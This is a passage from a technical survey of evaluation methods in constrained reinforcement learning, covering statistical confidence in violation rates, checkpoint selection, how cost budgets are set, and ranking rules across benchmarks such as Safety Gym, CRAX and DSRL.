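If none of n episodes goes over budget, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the true violation rate is about 3/n for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Tomilin and colleagues evaluate each finished policy over 128 episodes. With no violations in those episodes, the upper bound is 2.3%, and with one it is about 3.7%. Ten episodes without a violation give an upper bound of 26%, and 1,000 give 0.3%. Supporting a claim that fewer than one episode in a thousand violates the budget takes about 3,000 episodes without a violation.

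These bounds cover only how often violations occur, not how large they are. If 128 test episodes in Safety Gym each cost 5, the data are still compatible with a policy that spends 2.3% of its episodes entirely inside hazards, at a cost of 1,000 each. Its true mean cost would be about 28, which is over budget. Without some assumption about how costly the rare episodes can be, even 128 episodes within budget do not establish that the policy is feasible.

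The estimate of the mean is also noisy when the cost comes from rare events. Policy A's measured mean is always exactly 20. Policy B has the same true mean, but its episode costs have a standard deviation of 60. Over 128 episodes, the standard error is 5.3 and the measured mean is 25 or more about 21% of the time, so this feasible policy would be labelled unsafe in those evaluations. Over ten episodes, B has a 35% chance of showing no cost and a 26% chance of showing a mean of 40 or more.

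All of this assumes that the episodes are drawn independently from the conditions the claim covers. Running 128 episodes on the same 16 layouts provides less information about new layouts than running one episode on each of 128 layouts. Kwon and colleagues' episodes are not independent, because the ten episodes in a deployment share a task, a budget and a growing history. If a method had no violations in the 4,500 HalfCheetah episodes of one seed, the formula would give an upper bound of 0.07%. If violations depended entirely on the deployment, the effective sample size would be 450 and the bound 0.7%. If violations depended entirely on the speed limit, the effective sample size would be 30, the number of tasks, and the bound 9.5%. Kwon and colleagues account for this dependence by resampling whole tasks rather than single episodes when they calculate their intervals.

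Even with independent episodes, the bound applies only to the trained policy that was tested, under the conditions of the test. A policy from another training run, or the same policy in a changed environment, requires separate evidence.

### Which version of the policy?

A training run produces a series of saved policies, called checkpoints, and an evaluator has to decide which to test. For run B in the previous section, the final policy has a cost of 40, the best checkpoint has a cost of 0, and the average over late checkpoints is 20. Under a budget of 25, the run fails if the evaluator uses the final policy and passes if the evaluator uses the best checkpoint or the late average.

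Evaluating the final policy measures the result of training for a fixed time and stopping. Averaging over late checkpoints measures the algorithm's typical behaviour near the end of training, but the average describes a deployed system only if someone picks a saved policy at random for each episode. An engineer would often deploy the best checkpoint, so testing it is reasonable, provided that the episodes used to choose it are not also used to measure it.

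Selecting a checkpoint for its low measured cost makes the policy look safer than it is if the same episodes are used to report that cost. Suppose the cost limit is 25 and ten checkpoints all have a true mean cost of 27. A researcher runs each checkpoint for ten episodes, whose costs have a standard deviation of 10. Each checkpoint has about a 26% chance of a measured mean at or below the limit, so the chance that at least one appears to satisfy the constraint is about 95%. Running the chosen checkpoint for a fresh set of episodes removes this bias.

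Checkpoints from one run can differ a great deal. To build their teachers, Kwon and colleagues trained movement controllers and saved them after every 10% of training. The controller with the best validation score came after 10% of training in PointGoal and 30% in CarGoal, two navigation tasks, so training to the end would have produced a worse one. For each controller, they also chose a weaker checkpoint that earned roughly half as much return. In CarGoal, the teacher went over budget in 12.7% of episodes with the best checkpoint and 33.4% with the weaker one, compared with 12.3% and 25.6% in HalfCheetah. These gaps are probably larger than those between neighbouring checkpoints, because the weaker checkpoints were chosen for their poor performance.

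Whether a policy satisfies its constraint also depends on how it chooses actions. During training, a policy usually samples its actions at random. At test time, an evaluator can keep sampling or always take the mean or most probable action. Suppose a robot aims to pass 2 cm outside the edge of a hazard, but random actions spread its position around that path with a standard deviation of 2 cm. About 16% of its steps beside hazards would then be unsafe, or about 32 out of 200. Without the randomness, none of them would be unsafe.

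Removing randomness can also make a policy less safe. Suppose a policy takes a fast route with a cost of 40 with probability 0.55, and otherwise takes a careful route with no cost. When its actions are sampled, its mean cost is 22, which meets a budget of 25. If it always takes the most probable action during evaluation, it uses the fast route in every episode and its cost is 40. The deterministic version is a different policy, and training did not constrain its cost.

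Kwon and colleagues sample every action at test time. This matters for A-Lag because, in tasks with continuous actions, its multiplier can narrow the action distribution as well as shift its mean, and a test that always took the mean action would not capture the narrowing. In general, an evaluation supports a claim about deployment only if the deployed policy chooses actions the same way.

### Training logs and fresh tests

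Researchers sometimes estimate a finished policy's cost from the last part of its training curve, which needs no extra simulation. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi et al., 2025) checked how well this works on a suite of industrial planning and scheduling problems, such as deciding when to run power generators, how much stock to order and when to maintain compressors. For eight algorithms, it compared the average from the final stretch of training with the average over ten separate evaluation episodes. It counted gaps as significant if they exceeded both 100 in absolute terms and 30% in relative terms.

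Six of the eight environments discussed had a significant cost gap for at least one algorithm. The gap was significant in four environments for P3O, three for FOCOPS, two for SAC-Lagrangian, and one for its PID variant. Seven of the eight environments are deterministic, so most of these gaps must come from differences in the policy or in how it acts, rather than from randomness in the simulator.

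Ramanujam and colleagues suggest that the causes of the gaps depend on the type of algorithm. Algorithms that learn from stored experience, such as SAC-Lagrangian, can misestimate their current policy's cost, and penalties like those in P3O can adapt too late. The researchers did not test these explanations. They attribute any gaps for FOCOPS and CPO mainly to cautious updates that limit reward, not to failures in meeting the constraint. This is hard to reconcile with the three cost gaps they list for FOCOPS. Randomness in the training actions or a final policy update after the logged episodes could also produce a gap.

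Their threshold for a significant gap between training and evaluation cost is too coarse for judging feasibility. The budget in these experiments is 25. A policy with a training cost of 20 and an evaluation cost of 119 has no significant gap by this threshold, even though it goes from within budget to almost five times the budget. A change from 1,000 to 1,400 counts as significant, even though the policy is infeasible in both cases. It would be more useful to check whether both averages fall on the same side of the budget, and whether the evaluation average is far enough below it to allow for noise.

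### Limiting the chance of an unsafe policy

Policies trained with algorithms that have theoretical safety guarantees still need testing, because the guarantees depend on assumptions that a neural network trained for a limited time may not meet. Wachi and colleagues list CRPO and Sauté RL as guaranteeing safety once training has converged. CRPO takes a step to reduce cost whenever the estimated cost is over budget and a step to increase reward otherwise. Sauté RL adds the remaining budget to what the agent observes and targets the stricter requirement that every episode stay within budget. Tomilin and colleagues tested a version of each on 24 tasks, requiring only a mean cost below 25. CRPO met that requirement on 14 tasks and the Sauté variant on six.

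Seldonian algorithms offer a different type of guarantee. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, named them after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. An algorithm a takes a set of data D and returns a policy a(D). The user supplies a function g that is positive when a policy is unacceptable, along with a tolerated failure probability δ. The algorithm must satisfy

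$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

The probability is over the data that the algorithm receives, so with g(π) = J_C(π) − d and δ = 0.05, at least 95% of possible data sets must lead to a feasible policy. According to the journal version (Thomas, 2019), the standard approach mathematically defines the algorithm's goal of finding a good solution, while the Seldonian approach defines the designer's goal of building an algorithm with the required properties.

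A Seldonian guarantee does not by itself rule out policy B, because J_C is still an expectation and B's is 20. The user can fix this by changing the cost. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a signal that is −1 if undesirable behaviour occurred at any point in an episode and 0 otherwise. If "undesirable" means going over budget, the negative of this signal's average is the violation rate. Setting g to the violation rate minus 0.01 would then require, with 95% confidence, that the policy go over budget in at most 1% of episodes.

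A reinforcement learning experiment tested a Seldonian algorithm in a detailed simulator of human metabolism. The policy set how much insulin a person with type 1 diabetes should inject before a meal, and the algorithm had to improve on an initial treatment without making dangerously low blood sugar more common. A standard algorithm often returned treatments that made it more common, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, which by the 3/n rule puts its failure rate in that simulation below about 1.5%.

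An algorithm that always kept the initial treatment would also have a perfect record. Thomas and colleagues therefore reported how often each method changed the treatment, and found that theirs could make safe improvements with three to six months of data. A Seldonian algorithm needs the option to change nothing, or to return no policy, when there is too little data to support a change.

The price is the data needed to rule out an unsafe policy with confidence. Thomas and colleagues use standard statistical tools, among them Hoeffding's inequality. If every episode costs between 0 and M, the inequality implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

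$$J_C(\pi) \le \bar{C} + M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where C̄ is the average cost over n independent episodes that played no part in choosing the policy. In Safety Gym, M is 1,000. To certify a policy that averages 20 against a budget of 25, the second term has to be at most 5, which takes about 60,000 episodes when δ = 0.05. That is 60 million steps for the safety check alone, six times the full training run of a Point robot. If the data come from an older policy, as in the diabetes experiment, the uncertainty is usually greater still, since many of the old episodes say little about how the new policy would behave.

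Thomas and colleagues also use Student's t-test, which needs far fewer episodes because it uses the observed spread of costs instead of the worst possible range. With a standard deviation of 10, about a dozen episodes would be enough for the same certificate, and with policy B's standard deviation of 60, about 390. They call algorithms that rely on such approximations quasi-Seldonian, and note that strictly Seldonian ones tend to need too much data to be practical.

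The saving depends on the sample mean being roughly normally distributed, which fails when rare episodes have very high costs. For example, a policy with a cost of 10 in 98% of episodes and 1,000 in the other 2% has a mean cost of 29.8, so it is infeasible. But there is a 67% chance that twenty test episodes would include no high-cost episode. Every measured cost would then be 10, the sample variance would be zero, and the policy would pass a t-test.

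## How is the cost budget set, and how much depends on it?

The cost budget of 25 started in a set of experiments from 2019, in which Ray and colleagues used it for every constrained algorithm they ran and gave no reason for the number. Safety Gym itself reports costs but doesn't set a limit on them.

Later researchers mostly kept this budget. It is the usual one for Safety-Gymnasium, and Belouadah and colleagues used it to test CSPO. Ramanujam and colleagues also used it for power generation and stock ordering, where it doesn't limit time spent in hazards. Tomilin and colleagues apply it to all eight CRAX tasks, although a full episode lasts 200 steps on one task and 2,000 on others. A familiar number helps readers compare papers, but it can be strict on one task and lenient on another.

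A designer can sometimes derive a budget from a physical limit. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) gives the example of a robot that must finish its mission before its battery runs out, so the battery's capacity sets the budget. Safety Gym's budget of 25 is not based on a physical limit, so a result at that budget shows whether an algorithm can hit the target but doesn't show whether the target is safe enough for any particular use.

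### Binding and non-binding budgets

Comparing a budget with the cost of an agent trained on reward alone gives a rough sense of how strict the budget is. The table makes this comparison for unconstrained PPO on the easiest level of each CRAX task. The "budget per step" is 25 divided by the number of steps in a full episode.

| Task (Level 1) | Steps per episode | Budget per step | Cost of unconstrained PPO | Budget as a share of that cost |
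|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid Velocity | 2,000 | 0.0125 | 1,153.0 | 2% |
| Point Push | 2,000 | 0.0125 | 227.7 | 11% |
| Point Goal | 1,000 | 0.025 | 100.4 | 25% |
| Reacher Reach | 200 | 0.125 | 84.8 | 29% |
| Spider Lift | 500 | 0.05 | 59.5 | 42% |
| Point Circle | 1,000 | 0.025 | 45.0 | 56% |
| Humanoid Height | 1,000 | 0.025 | 20.2 | 124% |
| Walker Pathway | 2,000 | 0.0125 | 15.0 | 167% |

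To meet the budget, an agent has to cut PPO's cost by 98% on Humanoid Velocity but by only 44% on Point Circle. On the last two tasks, PPO is already within the budget and every method passes, so the methods can be compared only by return. On Walker Pathway, PPO is also within the budget at Level 2, with a cost of 21.8, and exceeds it only at Level 3, with a cost of 36.7.

When a budget is non-binding, an algorithm that ignores cost can rank as the best safe method. PPO is such an algorithm, and it had the highest return of all methods that stayed within budget on Level 1 of Humanoid Height and Level 2 of Walker Pathway.

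A Lagrangian algorithm should match its unconstrained counterpart when the budget is not binding, because λ starts at zero and rises only after a violation. On Humanoid Height, PPO had a return of 5,230 and a cost of 20.2, within the episodic budget of 25, but PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 2,793 and a cost of 6.4. One possible cause is that CRAX updates λ using the budget per step, while an episode ends early if the humanoid falls. A humanoid that falls after 200 steps with a cost of 10 is well within the episodic budget, but its cost per step is 0.05, twice the per-step limit, so λ would rise. Tomilin and colleagues did not test this explanation, and variation between runs may also contribute.

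Whether a budget counts as binding also depends on the baseline. In Tomilin and colleagues' experiments on Humanoid Height, PPO had a low cost, but SAC, the unconstrained counterpart of SAC-Lagrangian, exceeded the budget. PPO's low cost therefore doesn't prove that reward and safety don't conflict in this task, because PPO may not have found the riskier behaviour.

A researcher could make every budget binding by setting it to a fixed share of the cost an unconstrained agent incurs. At 25%, the budget would be 288 for Humanoid Velocity and 3.8 for Walker Pathway. CRAX similarly sets its speed limits as multiples of the speed an unconstrained agent reaches. This makes tasks more comparable in difficulty, but the budget then depends on how unsafe the unconstrained agent is, which has no bearing on how much harm is acceptable.

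### Discounted and undiscounted budgets

A budget of 25 also means different things depending on whether costs are discounted. If an agent incurs a steady cost of c per step for T steps, its two totals are

$$C_{\text{undiscounted}} = cT, \qquad C_{\text{discounted}} = c\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}.$$

With T = 1,000, γ = 0.99 and a constant cost of c per step, the undiscounted total is 1,000c and the discounted total is almost exactly 100c. An engineer who wants at most 25 unsafe steps per episode should give a limit of about 2.5 to an algorithm that constrains discounted cost, because a limit of 25 would allow about 250 unsafe steps.

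CRAX's formal constraint applies to discounted cost, but its results are undiscounted, so the constraint would be very loose if read literally. PPO's cost of 100.4 on Point Goal is about 10 when discounted, well below the budget of 25. If costs are spread evenly over full-length episodes, the discounted budget would be binding on only two of the eight tasks, Humanoid Velocity and Reacher Reach.

However, the algorithms do not follow the formal statement literally. They update the multipliers and penalties using the budget per step, which is an undiscounted limit. Accordingly, PPO-Lagrangian finished Point Goal with an undiscounted cost of 24.9. The mismatch is mostly a flaw in how the problem is written down, but someone who reimplemented the constraint from the formula would get a much more permissive benchmark.

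Converting between the two limits works only if the cost is steady. An agent that spends its first 25 steps in a hazard has a discounted cost of 22.2. If it spends 25 steps there starting at step 500, the discounted cost from the start of the episode is about 0.15. CRAX's formal constraint partly avoids this problem because it applies from every state, including the one at step 500.

The discount factor can affect whether an algorithm meets its budget. The Sauté variant in CRAX applies a separate discount factor to its remaining budget. On Point Goal, with the budget held at 25, its cost was 99.8 with a factor of 0.95, 93.6 with 0.99 and 0.2 with 0.999. The corresponding returns were 36.9, 34.6 and −0.6, so none of the three settings gave a policy that both met the budget and did the task.

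### What happens when the budget changes

Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with budgets of 15, 25 and 35, and its cost adapted to each budget. Tightening the budget from 25 to 15 reduced return substantially more than loosening it from 25 to 35 increased it.

For the best achievable policies, theory predicts an asymmetry in this direction. Let V(d) be the highest expected return possible with a budget of d. An agent that chooses at random before each episode between the best policy for 15 and the best policy for 35, with equal probability, has an expected cost of at most 25. The best policy for 25 must do at least as well as this mixture, so

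$$V(25) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}V(15)+\tfrac{1}{2}V(35) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad V(25)-V(15) \;\ge\; V(35)-V(25).$$

The robot example shows how much the budget can affect the return. The robot can use a fast policy (return 30, cost 60), use a careful one (return 22, cost 20) or stand still (return and cost 0). With a budget of 15, it does best by using the careful policy three-quarters of the time and standing still otherwise, for a return of 16.5. Mixing the careful and fast policies gives a return of 23 with a budget of 25, and 25 with a budget of 35. Tightening the budget from 25 to 15 therefore lowers the return by 6.5, while loosening it to 35 raises the return by 2.

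Trained networks need not obey this rule, since training can fall further short of the best policy at one budget than at another. The experiment suggests that PPO-Lagrangian does follow it for budgets between 15 and 35. It also means that the reward lost to safety at a loose budget will tend to underestimate the loss at a tight one. Because the sweep covers only one algorithm, finding out whether another method would do better at a budget of 15 would require a reward–cost curve for each method.

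Small differences in cost near the budget can also change a pass-or-fail score substantially. On Level 2 of CRAX, PPO-Lagrangian was within budget on all eight tasks and its PID variant on only four. On the other four, the variant's costs were 25.2, 25.3, 26.1 and 26.5. If the test had allowed any cost below 27, both methods would have passed all eight tasks. A practical remedy is to train with a slightly lower budget than the test uses. Here, a target of 23 would probably have been enough, with a small loss of return.

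### A budget of zero

For some kinds of harm, any positive budget seems wrong. Wagner and colleagues argue that if a cost represents a collision with a person, no number above zero is acceptable in an episode, and that a positive budget turns part of the problem statement into a setting to tune. They therefore use a budget of zero. Since costs are never negative, the average cost can be zero only if each episode's cost is zero with probability one. Discounting doesn't change this requirement, so the ambiguities described above disappear.

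Their algorithm, SB-TRPO (Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation), works out the largest cost reduction available within the trust region at each update. It then requires only a fixed share of that reduction, 75% in the main experiments, and uses the remaining freedom to raise reward. Wagner and colleagues compared it with ten existing algorithms on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds and 20 million steps per run. They set the budget of every existing algorithm to zero and otherwise kept the default settings of the SafePO library. These are some of the results for the Point robot on the hardest Goal level:

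| Method | Return | Mean cost | Episodes with no cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 17 | 79% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 88 | 34% |

No method came close to zero cost. SB-TRPO was unsafe in about a third of its episodes, and those had an average cost of roughly 56. It would still count as safe by the usual standard, which only requires the mean cost over all episodes to be below 25. CPO had fewer unsafe episodes, but its return was negative, which is worse than the return of a robot that never moves.

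There are good reasons to expect trouble from the older algorithms at zero. With a budget of zero, cost minus budget is never negative, so a Lagrangian algorithm can raise λ but never lower it. Suppose that a cautious policy has a return of 10, but randomness in its actions still causes an average of 0.5 unsafe steps per episode. Its score is 10 − 0.5λ, so standing still becomes the better option once λ passes 20, and no amount of later good behaviour brings λ back down. If λ starts low and rises slowly, the agent may instead remain unsafe until training ends. A positive budget avoids both problems because λ can settle at a level where cost matches the budget. (The PID variant is a partial exception, since the terms that respond to the current cost can shrink.)

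When CPO finds no policy within the trust region that meets the budget, it switches to a recovery step that reduces cost as fast as possible and ignores reward. At a budget of zero, a single unsafe step in a batch can trigger this recovery. Wagner and colleagues measured the angle between each update and the direction that would raise reward fastest on the Car Circle task. Most of CPO's updates were at 90 degrees or more, while most of SB-TRPO's were at 60 to 70 degrees.

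They also constructed a small example in which CPO can never recover the lost reward. To earn a reward, the agent must first enter a room, where one action is rewarded and another is unsafe. CPO can reduce cost by learning the safe action in the room or by entering the room less often. Under its update rule, the probability of entering never rises above its initial value. If the agent initially enters half the time, it can never earn more than half the best possible return, even though a perfectly safe policy earns the full return.

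The comparison is fair in one sense, since every method had the same goal and a budget of zero expresses that goal literally. The older methods also sometimes succeed. On the Hopper Velocity task, CPO had a return of 880 with no recorded cost, close to SB-TRPO's return of 860.

It is less fair as a test of what these algorithms can do. Their default settings come from a library that usually uses a budget of 25, and a starting value or step size for λ that works at that budget may be badly wrong at zero. Wagner and colleagues set SB-TRPO's own parameter, the required share of the cost reduction, to 75% on every task. Varying it between 60% and 90% traded reward smoothly against safety.

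Wagner and colleagues did rerun the older algorithms with a budget of 15. On the Velocity and Car Circle tasks, the algorithms became much less safe without gaining much reward. On the harder tasks, they gained a modest amount of reward but became clearly less safe. However, Wagner and colleagues estimate that the amount of violation needed for learning to progress is around 17 on the hardest navigation tasks and well below 1 on the Velocity and Circle tasks. A budget of 15 is far too loose for the Velocity and Circle tasks, so the loss of safety there is unsurprising. Budgets of 0.1 or 1 would have been a better test of whether a small allowance helps. The results support the claim that these algorithms do poorly on hard tasks when the budget is set to zero and nothing else is changed. It is still unclear whether a tuned Lagrangian algorithm with a small positive budget could match SB-TRPO.

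### Several budgets at once

Another way to avoid relying on a single arbitrary budget is to use several. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) introduced this in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* for offline safe RL, in which an algorithm learns only from recorded episodes. Their benchmark, DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), has data for 38 tasks, and they train each algorithm under a range of budgets to see how well it adapts. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the protocol as three budgets with three seeds each. *FAWAC* (2024) applies it with budgets of 10, 20 and 40 on tasks from Bullet-Safety-Gym, a suite with shorter episodes than Safety-Gymnasium.

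To put different budgets on one scale, Liu and colleagues divide cost by budget:

$$C_{\text{normalised}} = \frac{C_\pi+\epsilon}{\kappa+\epsilon},$$

where C_π is the policy's episodic cost, κ is the budget and ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. A value of 1 or less means that the policy is within budget. If the budget is zero, values above 1 depend heavily on ε. An episodic cost of 1 gives 2 when ε = 1 and 11 when ε = 0.1, so only the comparison with 1 is meaningful.

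Papers that follow the protocol usually average the normalised costs over the three budgets and call a method safe if the average is below 1. Such an average lets slack at one budget cancel a violation at another. Consider two imaginary agents:

| Agent | Cost at budget 10 | Cost at budget 20 | Cost at budget 40 | Average normalised cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 15 | 15 | 0.875 |
| B | 10.5 | 21 | 42 | 1.05 |

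Agent A counts as safe even though it does not adjust its cost to the budget and exceeds the strictest budget by 50%, while Agent B stays within 5% of every budget and counts as unsafe. Any agent with a constant cost of up to about 17 would also count as safe. This case is realistic because one method in DSRL imitates all of the recorded data and takes no budget as input. Averaging over seeds as well can hide a failed run in the same way. Reporting the normalised cost for each budget, along with the number of runs that met that budget, would solve both problems.

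Ray and colleagues normalise differently. They divide the amount by which a policy exceeds its budget by the amount by which unconstrained PPO exceeds it, and count policies within budget as zero:

$$\bar{M} = \frac{\max(0,\;J_C(\pi)-d)}{\max(10^{-6},\;J_C^{\text{PPO}}-d)}.$$

Slack on one task therefore cannot cancel a violation on another. With a budget of 25, a policy with a cost of 40 has a normalised violation of 0.2 if PPO's cost is 100 and 0.5 if PPO's cost is 55. Its normalised cost in the DSRL sense is 1.6 in both cases. This version needs a binding budget, because if PPO is within budget, the denominator is one millionth and the same policy scores 15 million.

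Some recent offline work has gone back to one budget per suite. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for Bullet-Safety-Gym and the driving simulator MetaDrive. This removes the averaging over budgets, but a normalised cost of 1 in its results means 10 units of cost in Safety-Gymnasium and 5 in the other two. A policy with a cost of 20 on a Safety-Gymnasium task would also meet the budget in most online RL papers but have twice the cost allowed here.

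In offline reinforcement learning, the difficulty of a budget also depends on the recorded data. A budget of 20 is fairly easy to meet if the data contain many episodes that cost less than 20 and still earn a good return. *FAWAC* includes a harder test that keeps the budget at 20 but deletes a random 90% of the episodes with costs between 0 and 30. The remaining episodes mostly have high costs, often with high rewards, so the algorithm has few examples of doing the task within budget.

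The cost limit used to prepare the training data can differ from the one used for the test. *DexDICE* (2026) describes an imitation method that learns from separate sets of safe and high-reward episodes, and reports how results change when the cost limit for labelling an episode "safe" varies from half to one and a half times the DSRL budget. The test budget stayed fixed, so the effect of changing the labelling limit was not mixed with the effect of a stricter or looser test. The average normalised cost was below 1 at every setting on all six tasks.

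## How can algorithms be ranked when reward trades against cost?

When one algorithm earns more reward and another incurs less cost, any ranking of them assumes something about how much reward a reduction in cost is worth. Few papers state that assumption. The example below shows what the common ranking rules assume, using the fast and careful robot policies from the first section and two new ones, with the budget still at 25.

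| Policy | Return | Cost | Excess over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 30 | 60 | 35 |
| Brisk | 26 | 27 | 2 |
| Careful | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Timid | 21 | 5 | 0 |

The most common rule discards every policy over budget and picks the one with the highest return from the rest, which here is the careful policy. This rule treats any excess as infinitely bad and any cost within the budget as harmless. The brisk policy loses because it exceeds the budget by 2, and even a robot that never moves would rank above it.

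A weighted score gives cost a finite weight, w. If the score is return minus w times the excess, the fast policy scores highest for w below 0.12, the brisk one for w between 0.12 and 2, and the careful one for any higher w. If the score is instead return minus w times the whole cost, the timid policy scores highest for every w above 0.23, and the careful policy, which is best under feasibility first, doesn't score highest for any w.

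Pareto dominance compares results without weighting reward against cost. One result dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one, and the results that nothing dominates form the Pareto front. This often leaves every result unranked. On return and total cost, all four policies are on the front. On return and excess cost, the careful policy dominates the timid one, because neither exceeds the budget and the careful one has a higher return. Choosing between total and excess cost therefore means deciding whether lowering cost that is already within the budget counts as an improvement.

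### Safety Gym's ranking rule and its results

Ray and colleagues rank agents first by feasibility, then by dominance. An agent that fails its constraint ranks below every agent that satisfies it. Between two agents that satisfy it after equal training, one dominates if it is at least as good on both return and cost rate and strictly better on one. They note that other rules will suit other situations.

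Equal training matters because some algorithms take a long time to become feasible. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) tested AS-SAC, a method that gives less credit for present and future reward after each violation instead of tracking a budget. On Safety-Gymnasium's PointGoal task, AS-SAC was over the cost limit after 1 million steps and within it after 3 million. A ranking that puts feasibility first would place it near the bottom at 1 million steps and possibly near the top at 3 million.

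Rewards and costs have different scales on different tasks, so Ray and colleagues divide return and cost rate by those of unconstrained PPO on the same task:

$$\bar{J}_R = \frac{J_R}{J_R^{\text{PPO}}}, \qquad \bar{\rho} = \frac{\rho}{\rho^{\text{PPO}}}.$$

The third measure is the normalised violation from the previous section, which is the excess over budget as a share of PPO's excess. Runs within budget count as zero. PPO scores 1 on all three measures by construction. The reference values for return and cost are averaged over the last five rounds of PPO's training to reduce noise. The results below are averages over Safety Gym's 18 constrained tasks, with three seeds per task and a budget of 25.

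| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

No algorithm in the table has exactly zero violation, but Ray and colleagues ask only for an average that is zero or within noise of zero. This allowance makes sense because runs below the cost limit don't offset runs above it. If half of an algorithm's runs have a cost of 20 and half have a cost of 30, and PPO has a cost of 100, the average violation is 0.033 even though the average cost is exactly at the limit of 25. Both Lagrangian methods can therefore reasonably be counted as roughly feasible. CPO, at 0.593, clearly can't, which contradicts the original CPO paper.

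Neither Lagrangian method dominates the other under this rule. TRPO-Lagrangian has the higher return, 0.331 against 0.24, but PPO-Lagrangian has the lower cost rate, 0.245 against 0.265. If the rule used final violation instead of cost rate, TRPO-Lagrangian would dominate.

The choice of tasks can also change whether one algorithm dominates another. For researchers with little computing power, Ray and colleagues recommend a subset of six tasks that includes every robot, task type and level. On that subset TRPO-Lagrangian does dominate, with a return of 0.565 against 0.38 and a cost rate of 0.322 against 0.323. That dominance depends on a difference of 0.001 in cost rate, measured with three seeds per task. TRPO-Lagrangian also dominates on the six Point tasks, but not on the Car tasks, the Doggo tasks, or either level alone.

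### Putting a price on violation

The same table gives a different winner for each price on violation. With a score of normalised return minus w times normalised violation, TRPO and CPO tie when

$$1.094 - 1.132w = 0.784 - 0.593w \quad\Longrightarrow\quad w = \frac{0.310}{0.539} \approx 0.58.$$

TRPO, which ignores cost, ranks first for any lower w. CPO ranks first from there to about 0.79, and TRPO-Lagrangian above that. In these units, w = 0.79 means that removing all of PPO's excess cost is worth 79% of PPO's return. CPO ranks above TRPO-Lagrangian for anyone who values safety less than that, even though CPO ends up more than halfway to PPO's level of violation.

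PPO is on the Pareto front for return and violation, since TRPO has more violation and CPO has less return, but no value of w ranks it first. An agent that chose randomly between CPO's and TRPO's policies before each episode could match PPO's violation with a return of about 1.02, compared with PPO's 1.0. A weighted sum can only rank a result first if no such mixture beats it, so it never selects a point where the front curves inward.

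The averages also combine three robots with quite different results:

| Tasks | Leader as w rises from zero |
|---|---|
| All 18 | TRPO to 0.58, CPO to 0.79, then TRPO-Lagrangian |
| Point | TRPO to 0.69, CPO to 1.30, then TRPO-Lagrangian |
| Car | TRPO to 0.66, CPO to 1.18, then PPO-Lagrangian |
| Doggo | PPO to 0.96, then TRPO-Lagrangian |

On the Point tasks, CPO dominates PPO, with slightly more return (1.005) and about a third of the violation. On the Doggo tasks, PPO dominates CPO, which has about half of PPO's return and slightly more violation. CPO leads overall in a narrow range, from 0.58 to 0.79, but that range doesn't match the results for either robot.

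The Doggo results weaken the case for TRPO-Lagrangian as well. Its normalised return there is 0.054 and PPO-Lagrangian's is 0.0, so both satisfy the constraint almost entirely by not doing the task. A ranking that puts feasibility first still places both above CPO. Ray and colleagues conclude that the constrained algorithms struggle to learn safe walking, although unconstrained ones do learn to walk.

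Dividing by PPO's return also has a weakness, because the ratio depends on where the reward scale has its zero. Suppose PPO earns 1,000 on a walking task and a constrained agent earns 500, for a normalised return of 0.5. If the designer adds a bonus of 1 for each of 1,000 steps and neither robot falls, the returns become 2,000 and 1,500, and the ratio rises to 0.75 even though neither agent's behaviour has changed. This matters little in Safety Gym, where a robot that does nothing earns roughly zero, but several CRAX tasks give a bonus at every step.

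Milosevic and colleagues summarise return and cost over environments and seeds with the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the results and averages the rest. This sensibly prevents one extreme score from deciding a comparison of returns, but for costs it drops the least safe runs. If eight runs have costs of 10, 12, 15, 18, 20, 22, 200 and 300, the interquartile mean is 18.75, which is within a budget of 25, while the ordinary mean is about 75.

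### Counting wins

Another way to compare algorithms across tasks with different scales is to count how often each one comes first. Tomilin and colleagues count a win for the algorithm with the highest return among those whose mean cost is below 25. They also report the share of tasks on which each algorithm kept its mean cost below that limit. CRAX has eight tasks at three levels, which gives 24 comparisons. PPOCost, in the table below, subtracts cost from reward with a fixed weight of 1.

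| Algorithm | Wins out of 24 | Share of tasks on which it was safe |
|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | 3 | 58% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 96% |
| PPO | 2 | 12% |
| PID variant of PPO-Lagrangian | 1 | 79% |
| PPOCost | 1 | 50% |
| Sauté variant of PPO | 1 | 25% |

Tomilin and colleagues call P3O and FOCOPS the strongest methods, and describe PPO-Lagrangian as the safest but unable to reach high returns. These three methods form a Pareto front on wins and safety, so a reader still has to decide how many wins to give up for a safer record.

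Counting wins also ignores the margin of each win. On the hardest level of Spider Lift, where a six-legged robot may put only some of its feet on the ground, P3O won with a return of 0.1, compared with 0.0 for the other methods that stayed within the budget and 15.6 for unconstrained PPO. None of the methods that met the budget had learned the task. P3O's win still counts the same as FOCOPS's win on the easiest level of Point Push, where FOCOPS's return of 64.3 was more than twice that of the next safe method.

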